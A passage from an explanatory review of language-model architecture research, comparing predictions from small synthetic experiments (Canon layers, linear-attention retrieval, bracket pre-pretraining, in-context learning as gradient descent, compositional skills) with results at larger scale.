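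Other laboratory claims held up less well at scale. According to Part 4.1, adding Canon layers never hurts a linear model. But at 1.3 billion parameters, Mamba2 scored 43.1 on MMLU with the layers and 45.4 without them, and the version with them scored lower throughout the second half of training. The ranking of designs by how much they gain from Canon layers is also less clear than Part 4.2 suggests. Part 4.2 reports that gated linear attention gained most and Mamba2 least, both in the laboratory and at scale, but in Part 4.1 Allen-Zhu had named Gated DeltaNet as the design that benefited least.

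### Finding facts in a passage

On average, the linear models with Canon layers matched or outscored transformers on standard benchmarks. But these benchmarks mostly test knowledge stored in the parameters. To test retrieval from the prompt, Allen-Zhu wrote five sentences giving people's birth years, spread them through unrelated Wikipedia text, and asked the models for one of the years.

Without the Wikipedia text, every design scored at least 99.1%. With 500 tokens of it, transformers still scored at least 99.5%, while the 8B linear models scored between 94.9% and 98.2% and some smaller ones did much worse. With 2,000 tokens, the best 8B linear model scored 68.2% and both 8B transformers stayed above 97%. The length of the training texts doesn't explain the gap, because the smaller linear models had trained on passages three or four times as long as those used for the transformers.

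Needle-in-a-haystack tests, such as the one with the "magic number", had suggested that linear models have no such weakness. Two of the 8B linear models scored 100% on one version with 8,000 tokens, twice their training length. Allen-Zhu argues that the hidden sentence stands out so much that any model gets a strong signal to store it. A birth year in ordinary prose does not stand out this way. The birth-year test also has five very similar sentences, which probably have similar keys and so interfere with one another in memory.

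As on Depo, lack of space is not the cause, since each block's memory in the 8B models holds about a million numbers. This agrees with the laboratory's explanation that linear models store or retrieve information imprecisely, but Allen-Zhu acknowledges that accuracy scores can't show whether storage or retrieval is at fault. Much longer training might reduce the weakness, though Roger Waleffe and colleagues independently found that an 8B Mamba2 model still retrieved poorly from a list of phone numbers after 3.5 trillion tokens. Mixing in some attention layers helped, and several open models, including Qwen3-Next and Falcon-H1, now combine attention with linear layers.

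### Two-step questions

The two-step, or two-hop, test gives three people's birth years, then states that each of three other people was born in the same year as one of the first three. The model must then give the birth year of someone in the second group. The prompt has about 100 tokens, and guessing among the three years gives 33.3% accuracy.

Only the 8B transformers did noticeably better than guessing. They scored about 50%, and most of that advantage disappeared when the prompt included 500 tokens of background text. Other wordings and other kinds of fact gave similar results. The models could answer one-step questions in almost the same format, so the wording was probably not the obstacle.

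These are base models with no post-training, and they had to answer immediately, without worked examples or written steps. They also trained on relatively few tokens; Olmo 3 used nearly six times as many. The results are therefore weak evidence about the limits of current systems. GPT-6 Astra, for example, can chain four or five recalled facts without writing out the steps.

The table compares the main predictions at all three scales.

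| Prediction | Laboratory, up to 100 million parameters | 1.3B parameters, 100 billion tokens | 1.3B–8B parameters, 1–2 trillion tokens | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canon layers improve transformers | Chains 2–4 times as long | No clear gain | At 8B, MMLU rises from 60.6 to 62.4, and about 30% fewer tokens give the same score | Partly confirmed |
| With Canon layers, gated linear attention matches Gated DeltaNet | About equal on three of five tasks | Equal within the noise | Averages within 0.3 points, but Gated DeltaNet leads on MMLU at 3B and 8B | Partly confirmed |
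| Linear models retrieve less reliably | Errors even on one-step questions | Gap with 500 background tokens or fewer | At 8B with 2,000 background tokens, at best 68.2%, against more than 97% for transformers | Partly confirmed |
| Linear models learn chains of steps more slowly | Chains a half to a quarter as long | All models guess | Nearly all models guess | Not yet testable |

The first three verdicts are only partial because the laboratory's explanations haven't been tested at scale. For Canon layers, the effect sizes are also hard to compare, because no formula converts an increase in chain length on Depo into points on MMLU.

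### Is the laboratory the better instrument?

Allen-Zhu at first judged synthetic experiments against real pretraining, but later suggested that synthetic experiments are closer to being the standard for comparing designs. The benefit of Canon layers was obvious in small synthetic runs but became visible on real text only with at least ten times the usual academic training budget. Differences in how well designs follow chains are still visible only in synthetic runs. On this view, when two designs score within a point of each other, the experiment often can't show which is better.

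That is clearly correct for a test on which every model guesses. Applied without limits, though, it would make the laboratory impossible to refute: a gain on real text would count in its favour, and the absence of one would count only against the experiment. Allen-Zhu replies that the earlier null result for Canon layers was no evidence against them, because the same design showed a gain once the experiment became sensitive enough. This is a fair answer for Canon layers. The larger runs put that prediction at real risk, since eight matched pairs without a gain would have been hard to explain away. (Part 4.2 used both more tokens and better data, and Allen-Zhu can't say which of them made the difference.)

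The reply does not help with predictions that have yet to succeed. For those, researchers need to say in advance which test would be sensitive enough. For instance, to test whether linear models learn chains more slowly, a team could add two-step examples to the pretraining text of a transformer and a linear model of equal size, with enough examples for the transformer to clearly learn the skill. If the linear model learned just as fast, the prediction from the synthetic tasks would have been wrong.

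Allen-Zhu's rule also weakens one of the conclusions in Part 4.2. If a gap of less than a point often means that the experiment can't separate two designs, then a gap of 0.3 points does not show that gated linear attention performs as well as Gated DeltaNet. The matching loss curves are better evidence that it does. But Allen-Zhu argues in the same paper that loss reveals little about retrieval and reasoning, the skills for which a better memory should matter most.

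The dates matter too, because the same person made the predictions and tested them. The prediction about transformers dates from May 2025, and the first of the large models came out that July. For Gated DeltaNet, the laboratory experiments may well have come before the results at 1 to 8 billion parameters, but readers can't confirm it. According to a note on the conference version of Part 4.1, Allen-Zhu added those experiments in a later version, and the current text cites both together. For the linear designs in Part 4.2, Allen-Zhu chose the smaller gates partly from real-text runs that the paper does not report. Developing those designs and the rules for comparing them took roughly a million further GPU-hours. The paper also gives only the outcome of the experiments on combining attention with linear layers, none of which made two-step reasoning reliable.

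The Canon recipe for transformers also makes two changes at once. It adds Canon layers and weakens rotary position encoding, the usual way to give attention the distance between tokens, by applying it to only a quarter of the numbers attention compares. Allen-Zhu justifies this with a laboratory finding that Canon layers partly replace the encoding, so applying it to a quarter works better than applying it to all or none. That is a good reason to use the combination, but it doesn't show how much each change contributed in the large runs. With 4,000 tokens of background text, the recipe raised the 1.3B transformer's retrieval score from 39.8% to 93.1%. At that length the whole prompt can exceed the longest text the model saw in training, so the weaker encoding probably accounts for part of the improvement.

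The linear models have no explicit position encoding, so their results help separate the effect of adding Canon layers from the effect of changing the position encoding. With Canon layers, gated linear attention reached the MMLU score it had without them using 24% fewer tokens at 8 billion parameters and 62% fewer at 1.3 billion. So the layers can help without any change to position encoding, at least in that design.

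Allen-Zhu concludes from the two-step failures that developers should include examples of reasoning early in pretraining instead of saving them for later stages. None of the 64 runs tests this advice. The code and results for all 64 runs are public, so other researchers can repeat the comparisons, but only the transformers' weights are available.

### An independent test and early adopters

The closest independent test of the Canon layers themselves is *Dynamic Short Convolutions Improve Transformers* (Sieberling, Runwal and colleagues, 2026), from MIT and the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab. It compares transformers with and without a short convolution on attention's inputs, one of the four Canon positions. The table gives each model's average score on 11 tasks and its perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token, where lower is better).

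| Model | Training tokens | Perplexity, without and with | Task average, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 million parameters | 15 billion | 19.12, 18.66 | 47.3, 46.9 |
| 2 billion parameters | 100 billion | 11.71, 11.50 | 58.4, 58.9 |
| 7 billion parameters, mixture of experts | 100 billion | 9.86, 9.74 | 62.5, 63.0 |

The convolution slightly improved text prediction at every size, while some task scores rose and others fell. Allen-Zhu found much the same with 100 billion tokens. Part 4.2 reported larger gains, but it used four positions and at least ten times as much text, so this result neither confirms nor contradicts them. Sieberling and colleagues also trained every design at one learning rate, about a tenth of those in Part 4.2.

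Adding QK-norm, a common technique that rescales queries and keys before attention compares them, removed most of the benefit in the smallest model. The convolution then lowered perplexity only from 18.69 to 18.56. But the 1.3B and 3B transformers in Part 4.2 also used QK-norm, and the full Canon recipe raised their MMLU scores by at least as many points as it raised the 8B model's in the trillion-token runs. QK-norm may therefore replace a convolution at one position but not the whole recipe.

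Sieberling and colleagues also checked the laboratory finding, described in Part 4.1, that Mamba2 depends more on its built-in convolution than Gated DeltaNet does. Removing the convolution from these linear models raised perplexity from 19.30 to 20.26 in Mamba2 but only from 18.75 to 18.93 in Gated DeltaNet. Average task scores did not fall in either model, so the two results agree only on how well the models predict text.

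The paper mainly proposes convolutions that, unlike Canon layers, weight the preceding tokens differently for each token. Allen-Zhu had not pursued this idea because it was unclear whether the benefit would justify the extra computation. In models of up to 2 billion parameters, Sieberling and colleagues estimate that a plain transformer would need 1.33 times as much compute to match one with these convolutions on attention's inputs, and 1.6 times as much to match one with them throughout the network. The larger gain from using them throughout supports the laboratory's finding that mixing neighbouring tokens also helps outside attention, though with a different kind of layer.

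Two very large open models, Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling (about a trillion parameters) and Marin (535 billion), now include short convolutions. Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* describes a convolution that reads the current token and those just before it, and the guide from vLLM, a program for running language models, lists four in each of Inkling's layers. The developers of both models evidently thought the convolutions worthwhile, but adoption is not a controlled test. Inkling also replaced rotary position encoding with another method, so we can't tell from its scores what the convolutions contributed. Raschka has asked for controlled ablations of the convolutions.

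### Predicting loss from simple tasks

Before Canon layers, Poli, Thomas and colleagues (2024) tested the laboratory idea more broadly in *Mechanistic Design and Scaling of Hybrid Architectures*. They asked whether synthetic tasks that take only minutes to train could predict how well a design would do at larger scale. They built 21 networks, each two blocks deep, and scored them on six tasks. In some, the network had to recall pairs of tokens from its prompt, with or without distracting noise. In others, it had to copy selected tokens, compress a sequence into a single token, or memorise a fixed set of pairs. They then trained more than 500 language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters and found the lowest perplexity each design could reach for a given amount of compute.

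Within one family of designs, synthetic scores predicted perplexity well. The researchers improved Hyena, a network that uses long convolutions in place of attention, in several steps, such as alternating its layers with attention layers. Versions with higher synthetic scores also had lower perplexity at every compute budget. The same was true of Mamba and a version of it combined with attention. The relationship was noisier across families. Scores on the memorisation task did not help predict perplexity, probably because they were nearly the same for every design.

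Allen-Zhu excludes tasks like these as too shallow, and the target is the measure he trusts least. Simple recall and copying may be enough to choose a design that predicts text well, while deeper tasks are needed to compare designs on reasoning. Sieberling and colleagues give another example of using simple tasks to compare designs for text prediction. On the tasks from Poli and colleagues, a plain transformer averaged 0.71, one with fixed convolutions 0.79 and one with flexible convolutions 0.82. The three designs ranked in the same order by perplexity on real text.

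A ranking from synthetic tasks can still fail when the training text is represented differently. When Poli and colleagues trained on individual bytes instead of tokens, the standard transformer did worse than every alternative they tried, including Hyena and Mamba models with no attention. They conclude that the ranking of designs depends heavily on the kind of data and how it is divided into tokens. One set of synthetic scores gives only one ranking, so a developer has to check that the tasks resemble the intended data before relying on the scores.

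## When the effect or its explanation does not carry over

An effect found in small models can carry over to larger ones even if the original explanation for it is wrong. Training briefly on brackets before real text still helps models with 7 billion parameters, but probably not by teaching them grammar. Three other results from small models have less support in larger ones. Two of these are that models learn from examples in a prompt by a form of gradient descent, and that this kind of learning fades as training continues. The third involves synthetic exercises in combining rules, which models learned almost perfectly while improving little at anything else.

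### Brackets before English

In *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) tested pre-pretraining, a brief first training phase on artificial sequences. They expected an artificial language to help if it had nested or crossing dependencies, as sentences do, and transformers could learn its rules well enough to apply them to longer strings. They trained models with 160 million parameters on one of four artificial languages and then on web text.

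| Language | Example | Effect on predicting English |
|---|---|---|
| One kind of bracket, nested | ((())) | Helped |
| Many kinds, nested | ([{}]) | Helped more |
| Many kinds, allowed to cross | ([{])} | Helped most |
| A string followed by its copy | 123123 | Did not help |

Warming up on random strings did harm, so the choice of warm-up data matters. With a warm-up of about 30 million tokens of crossing brackets, a model with 1 billion parameters needed 1.10 billion tokens in total to reach the loss that a model without this warm-up reached after 1.63 billion, or about a third fewer tokens.

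Hu and colleagues concluded that the brackets had given the models a grammatical prior, a readiness to learn the structure of sentences. The models also did better on BLiMP, a grammar test. As further evidence, they identified the half of the attention heads (the separate units within each attention layer) that mattered most for the brackets. After training on English, the model predicted English better with only these heads switched on than with only the other half or a random half. The model had therefore reused these heads, but a head that finds a bracket's partner might be useful for looking up any earlier word, not only for grammar.

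### Testing pre-pretraining at larger scale

In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, Atsuki Yamaguchi and colleagues trained models with 500 million to 7 billion parameters, starting with about 1 billion tokens of crossing brackets. They trained each of the three smaller sizes on four mixtures of web text, code and mathematics. After 21 billion tokens of pretraining, nine of the twelve combinations of size and mixture had gained at least 0.6 points on a set of ten benchmarks, with an average gain of 1.6 among those nine.

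The benefit also persisted with longer training. On the Marin mixture, a 3B model with pre-pretraining averaged 62.3 after 63 billion tokens, while one without it averaged 62.0 after 84 billion. One billion tokens of brackets therefore saved at least 21 billion tokens of text. At 7 billion parameters, the gain was smaller, averaging 0.6 points, but it was 1.0 point at the end of the run.

The extra training steps might have helped regardless of the data, so the researchers ran a control with the same 500 steps of early training on ordinary text from the pretraining mixture. The control changed the average score by only −0.2 to +0.4 points, depending on model size, and training on brackets scored higher in ten of the twelve combinations. The gains therefore came from the synthetic data rather than the extra steps.

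With the Olmo 3 mixture, the brackets raised the 500M model's average by 0.7 points, but lowered the 1B model's by 0.5 and left the 3B model's unchanged. To find out why, Yamaguchi and colleagues changed the Marin mixture for 3B models.

| Pretraining text | Gain from brackets |
|---|---|
| Full Marin mixture | 1.9 points |
| Mathematics raised from 1.3% to 17% | 2.0 |
| General web text only | 1.5 |
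| Educational web pages only | 1.0 |
| 82% code and 18% mathematics, no web text | 0.2 |

The second row has the same share of web text as the Olmo 3 mixture, so neither that share nor extra mathematics explains the exception. The ordinary 3B model trained on the Olmo 3 mixture scored slightly lower than the 1B model, so something else may have limited learning in those runs. The last row is also hard to interpret, because the benchmarks are in English and a model trained only on code and mathematics may do too badly on them for any benefit to show.

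### Grammar or retrieval?

If the brackets taught grammar, BLiMP scores should have risen along with the others. They rose in nine of the twelve combinations, but the average gain was larger than the variation between checkpoints in only one. For the benchmark average, the gain was larger than the variation in ten. BLiMP scores fluctuated so much that in half of the combinations, the change at the last checkpoint had the opposite sign to the average change over six checkpoints. One 500M model gained 2.9 points at the last checkpoint but lost 0.3 on average.

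Yamaguchi and colleagues propose that the brackets teach long-range retrieval, or finding a particular item much earlier in the text. To match a closing bracket, a model has to look back past any number of other symbols. In their retrieval test, each passage contains a list of nouns twice, and the loss on these passages fell in all twelve combinations. The largest benchmark gains also came on tests such as LAMBADA, where the answer depends on earlier text.

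The best evidence comes from changing the artificial task. In a cellular automaton, a fixed rule updates each cell of a grid based on its neighbours. The model reads successive grid states and has to look back to the previous one, but nothing is nested. This task raised 3B models' benchmark scores by 1.2 points on average, almost as much as the 1.3 points from crossing brackets. Training on removing repeated numbers from a list, which requires remembering which numbers have appeared but not where, lowered scores by 7.2 points.

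Retrieval is therefore a better explanation than grammar, but it has problems too. When the researchers repeated the 3B Marin experiment with three seeds, benchmark scores rose by 1.7 to 1.9 points in all three runs, but retrieval improved in only two. With the Olmo 3 mixture, retrieval improved at 3 billion parameters but benchmark scores did not. The retrieval measure also averages the loss over the whole passage, so a model that predicts English better will score better on it even if it is no better at retrieval.

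The copying language is also hard to reconcile with the idea that retrieval practice causes the gain. To continue 123123, a model has to look up the right position in the first half, which is a very pure form of retrieval, but Hu and colleagues found no benefit from training on this language. A lack of retrieval practice might explain why removing repeated numbers did not help, but not why it did so much harm. The verdict on pre-pretraining is "partly confirmed" because the gain persists but its cause remains uncertain.

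### In-context learning as gradient descent

A language model can often learn a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its parameters, which is called in-context learning. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) showed that a single attention layer could do this by imitating gradient descent, the method used to adjust a network's parameters during training.

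Suppose the prompt contains *N* pairs of inputs *x*ᵢ and outputs *y*ᵢ, then a new input *x*. A simple learner could assume that *y* = *Wx* and look for the table of weights *W* that minimises the squared error

*L* = (1/2*N*) Σᵢ ‖*Wx*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ‖².

If *W* starts at zero, one step of gradient descent with learning rate *η* changes it to

*W* = (*η*/*N*) Σᵢ *y*ᵢ *x*ᵢᵀ.

The prediction for the new input is then

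*Wx* = (*η*/*N*) Σᵢ *y*ᵢ (*x*ᵢ · *x*).

Linear attention, which skips the usual step of turning the attention weights into proportions, computes the same kind of sum for a query. If each *x*ᵢ is a key, each *y*ᵢ is a value and *x* is the query, the layer's output is the result of one gradient step.

For example, if the prompt contains the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) and the model has to predict the output for 3, the sum is 2 × (1 × 3) + 4 × (2 × 3) = 30. Dividing by *N* = 2 and multiplying by a learning rate of 0.4 gives 6, which is correct if the rule is to double the input.

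Such a layer can represent this method but might not learn it, so the researchers trained one on an endless supply of random regression problems, each with ten examples and a new hidden rule. Its predictions became almost identical to those of a single gradient step. The researchers suggested that in-context learning in language models works in a similar way, but they expected their simplified layers to explain only part of it.

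### The test on LLaMA

In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) tested this question on LLaMA-7B, which had learned from ordinary text. They gave the model up to eight examples of a task in its prompt, and separately fine-tuned it on the same examples. If the two methods were equivalent, they should have produced similar predictions.

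Prompting and fine-tuning produced considerably different predictions. Reordering the examples in a prompt changed the ten most probable next tokens less than switching from prompting to fine-tuning did. Fine-tuning on eight examples also reached only 42% accuracy on AG News, a test of sorting news stories by topic, and needed 512 examples to reach 69%, roughly what prompting achieved with far fewer.

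The researchers also tested whether the order of the examples mattered. Gradient descent on a batch adds up the contributions of all the examples, so their order can't affect the result. But LLaMA's answers changed with the order, and they changed more than when the researchers fine-tuned with methods that can depend on order.

A third objection, that LLaMA's weights are not sparse enough to fit the published construction, is weak. In a model of LLaMA's size, more than 99.99% of the entries in the construction's key and query tables would be zero, and LLaMA's tables are nowhere near that sparse. But von Oswald and colleagues point out that only certain products of the tables have to match the construction, and two tables full of non-zero numbers can have a product that is mostly zeros.

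These results rule out the idea that prompting LLaMA is equivalent to fine-tuning it, so the verdict on that claim is "not found". They are weaker evidence against a gradient-like step within a few layers, which would update a small temporary model in the network's activations without changing the network's parameters. Shen and colleagues tried to approximate such a step by fine-tuning only one part of one layer, but they could not search every place the temporary model might be. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) extends the laboratory work to a version of gradient descent for classification and to standard attention, which the original construction left out.

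The difference in training probably explains most of the gap. The laboratory models trained only on regression problems, so a regression method was the best thing they could learn. LLaMA learned to predict text of every kind. Given a few labelled news stories, it can recognise a familiar task and use what it learned in training about sport or business, without having to learn the task from the examples.

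### Does in-context learning fade?

In 2023 Aaditya Singh and colleagues reported that in-context learning can appear in a small transformer and later disappear. Their networks read sequences of items with labels, then had to label one more item. Each item kept the same label throughout training, so the network could either find the answer in the prompt or memorise it. It relied on the prompt at first and on memory later. Both methods give the right answer in training, so the switch doesn't show up in the loss. Researchers have to test for it with prompts that leave out the right label or give the items new labels.

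Induction heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and retrieve what followed it. An early explanation of why in-context learning fades was that a network no longer needs these heads once it has memorised the labels. But *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) also found fading in a one-layer network that never forms them. It explains fading as a trade-off in which memorising gives a lower loss but takes over later because it requires a more complicated solution. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) studies how in-context learning and memorising interact in a smaller network, and argues that its findings may apply to larger ones.

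*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) attributes fading to underfitting. On this account, the network is learning to memorise from the start, but a half-learned memorising solution happens to behave like a general rule. The general behaviour disappears as the fit improves.

If either of the last two explanations is right, fading depends on a set of tasks small enough for the network to memorise. Pretraining on trillions of tokens from the web seldom involves such a set, so there should be less fading there, except perhaps on material that recurs very often.

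The evidence from real pretraining fits this expectation, though it comes from studies with other aims. Shen and colleagues studied GPT-J, an older open model, and found that its ability to label news stories from examples changed little over the part of training they examined. But the model could have switched away from using the examples without losing accuracy, since a story about football is obviously about sport even without them.

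*From Copying to Composition* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses a task that a model can't solve from memory, because every prompt defines new word endings and asks the model to combine them. In OLMo-2-7B, accuracy rose above chance only after about 1.5 trillion tokens. The model began to rely mainly on the relevant part of the prompt even earlier, and still did at every later checkpoint. Two other models temporarily and partly returned to copying a misleading example. None of this resembles the lasting loss in small networks, but one unusual skill is too little evidence for a verdict of "not found". A better test would run saved checkpoints of a large model on prompts with swapped labels, so that "sport" means business.

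Training data also affects how much a model relies on the prompt. In *Information Abundance Paradox*, Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters on exam questions, each with eight documents. When all eight were on the question's subject, the models became better at using helpful documents, but they did worse without documents and were more easily misled by false ones. This shift towards the prompt is the opposite of fading. The experiment compared different training data, not stages of training, but it suggests that longer training doesn't inevitably cause fading.

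### Copying and combining

In one of Yang and colleagues' prompts, the endings "-il" and "-or" mean small and big, while "-um" and "-nak" mean one and many. The prompt also includes examples, such as "zud-or-um" for one big zud, and the model must produce the word for many big wugs. The right answer is "wug-or-nak", but a model that copies the closest example writes "wug-or-um". Of 17 models, six strongly preferred the copied answer, eight the right one, and three were in between. Size alone did not determine the result, since Pythia-12B copied and Qwen3-1.7B combined the endings correctly.

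To teach the skill to SmolLM2-1.7B, which had copied, the researchers continued its pretraining for a billion tokens and replaced 3% of the text with synthetic documents that define endings and then ask for combinations. The words and endings differed from those in the test. The model then wrote the right form for 99.4% of 160 test prompts, compared with 1.3% after the same amount of ordinary text. Real passages that define a term and later use it did not help.

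On five outside tasks, such as translating simple commands into actions by following examples, no score changed by more than 0.03. This doesn't show that the skill failed to transfer, because all five tasks had missed a threshold that the researchers set in advance for using a task as evidence. The 1.7B model probably scored near the bottom of the scale on these tasks, since the researchers turned instead to larger models that scored well above it. If a model lacks some other skill that a task requires, learning to combine rules can't raise its score. The nearly uniform failure on two-step questions in the architecture experiments is hard to interpret for the same reason. Each outside task also had only 200 or 300 questions, so a change of 0.03 amounts to six or nine answers.

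The larger models gave a clearer result. Yang and colleagues used LoRA to train five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on the synthetic documents. All five then wrote the right forms at least 91% of the time, but none met the preset standard for transfer to other tasks. Llama 3.1 gained 12 points on one outside task in one version of the training, but lost 7 on another, and OLMo-2 lost 17 to 22 points at following commands. The study therefore found no broader transfer from this light form of fine-tuning. We cannot yet tell from these results whether a billion tokens of continued pretraining would do more in a model that can already attempt the outside tasks.

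The models had learned more than a list of endings. In a smaller, 360-million-parameter model, the training also improved performance with arbitrary codes and with real noun endings from Southern Quechua. These versions look different but have the same structure, and the skill did not extend to tasks with a different structure.

More varied exercises carried over to new datasets. The researchers had a language model turn passages from real documents into exercises that define a label, term or rule and then ask a question about it. When the prompt gave question types made-up names, SmolLM2-1.7B fine-tuned on these exercises scored 17.6 points higher at sorting questions by type than a model fine-tuned on the original documents. Accuracy on two other datasets rose by 17.2 and 3.7 points. But scores on the word-ending test did not improve, and scores on some reasoning tasks fell by a few points.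 The model had become better at using labels defined in the prompt, the skill that most of the exercises trained.

### Warning signs

A model that trains on only one task may learn a method that a language model would not need. The regression networks had nothing else to learn, and the networks whose in-context learning faded could memorise every item. Mixing the synthetic examples into ordinary text is a better test of whether a model will learn the same method in real training. Yang and colleagues did this, and SmolLM2 learned the skill even though the synthetic documents made up only 3% of the text.

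An explanation also deserves less confidence if nobody has tested the proposed cause separately. Bracket languages combine nesting with looking back, so an experiment that uses only brackets can't show which of the two helps. The cellular automaton experiment separated the two. Yang and colleagues ran a similar test on the 360M model, using documents in which every combination they asked about had already appeared with another word. The model learned to produce new combinations about as well as before, so practice with unseen combinations was not the cause. Generating such variations takes very little compute, so researchers can test an explanation this way before paying for a large run.

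The last warning sign is a test that closely resembles the training examples. A score of 99.4% on new words in a familiar format is weak evidence about performance in other formats, and failures on letter puzzles are equally weak evidence that all written reasoning is illusory. Tasks from outside the synthetic training are more informative, but only if the model can already do them some of the time. Researchers should therefore measure its scores on those tasks before the synthetic training begins, and replace any task on which it scores near zero or near 100%.
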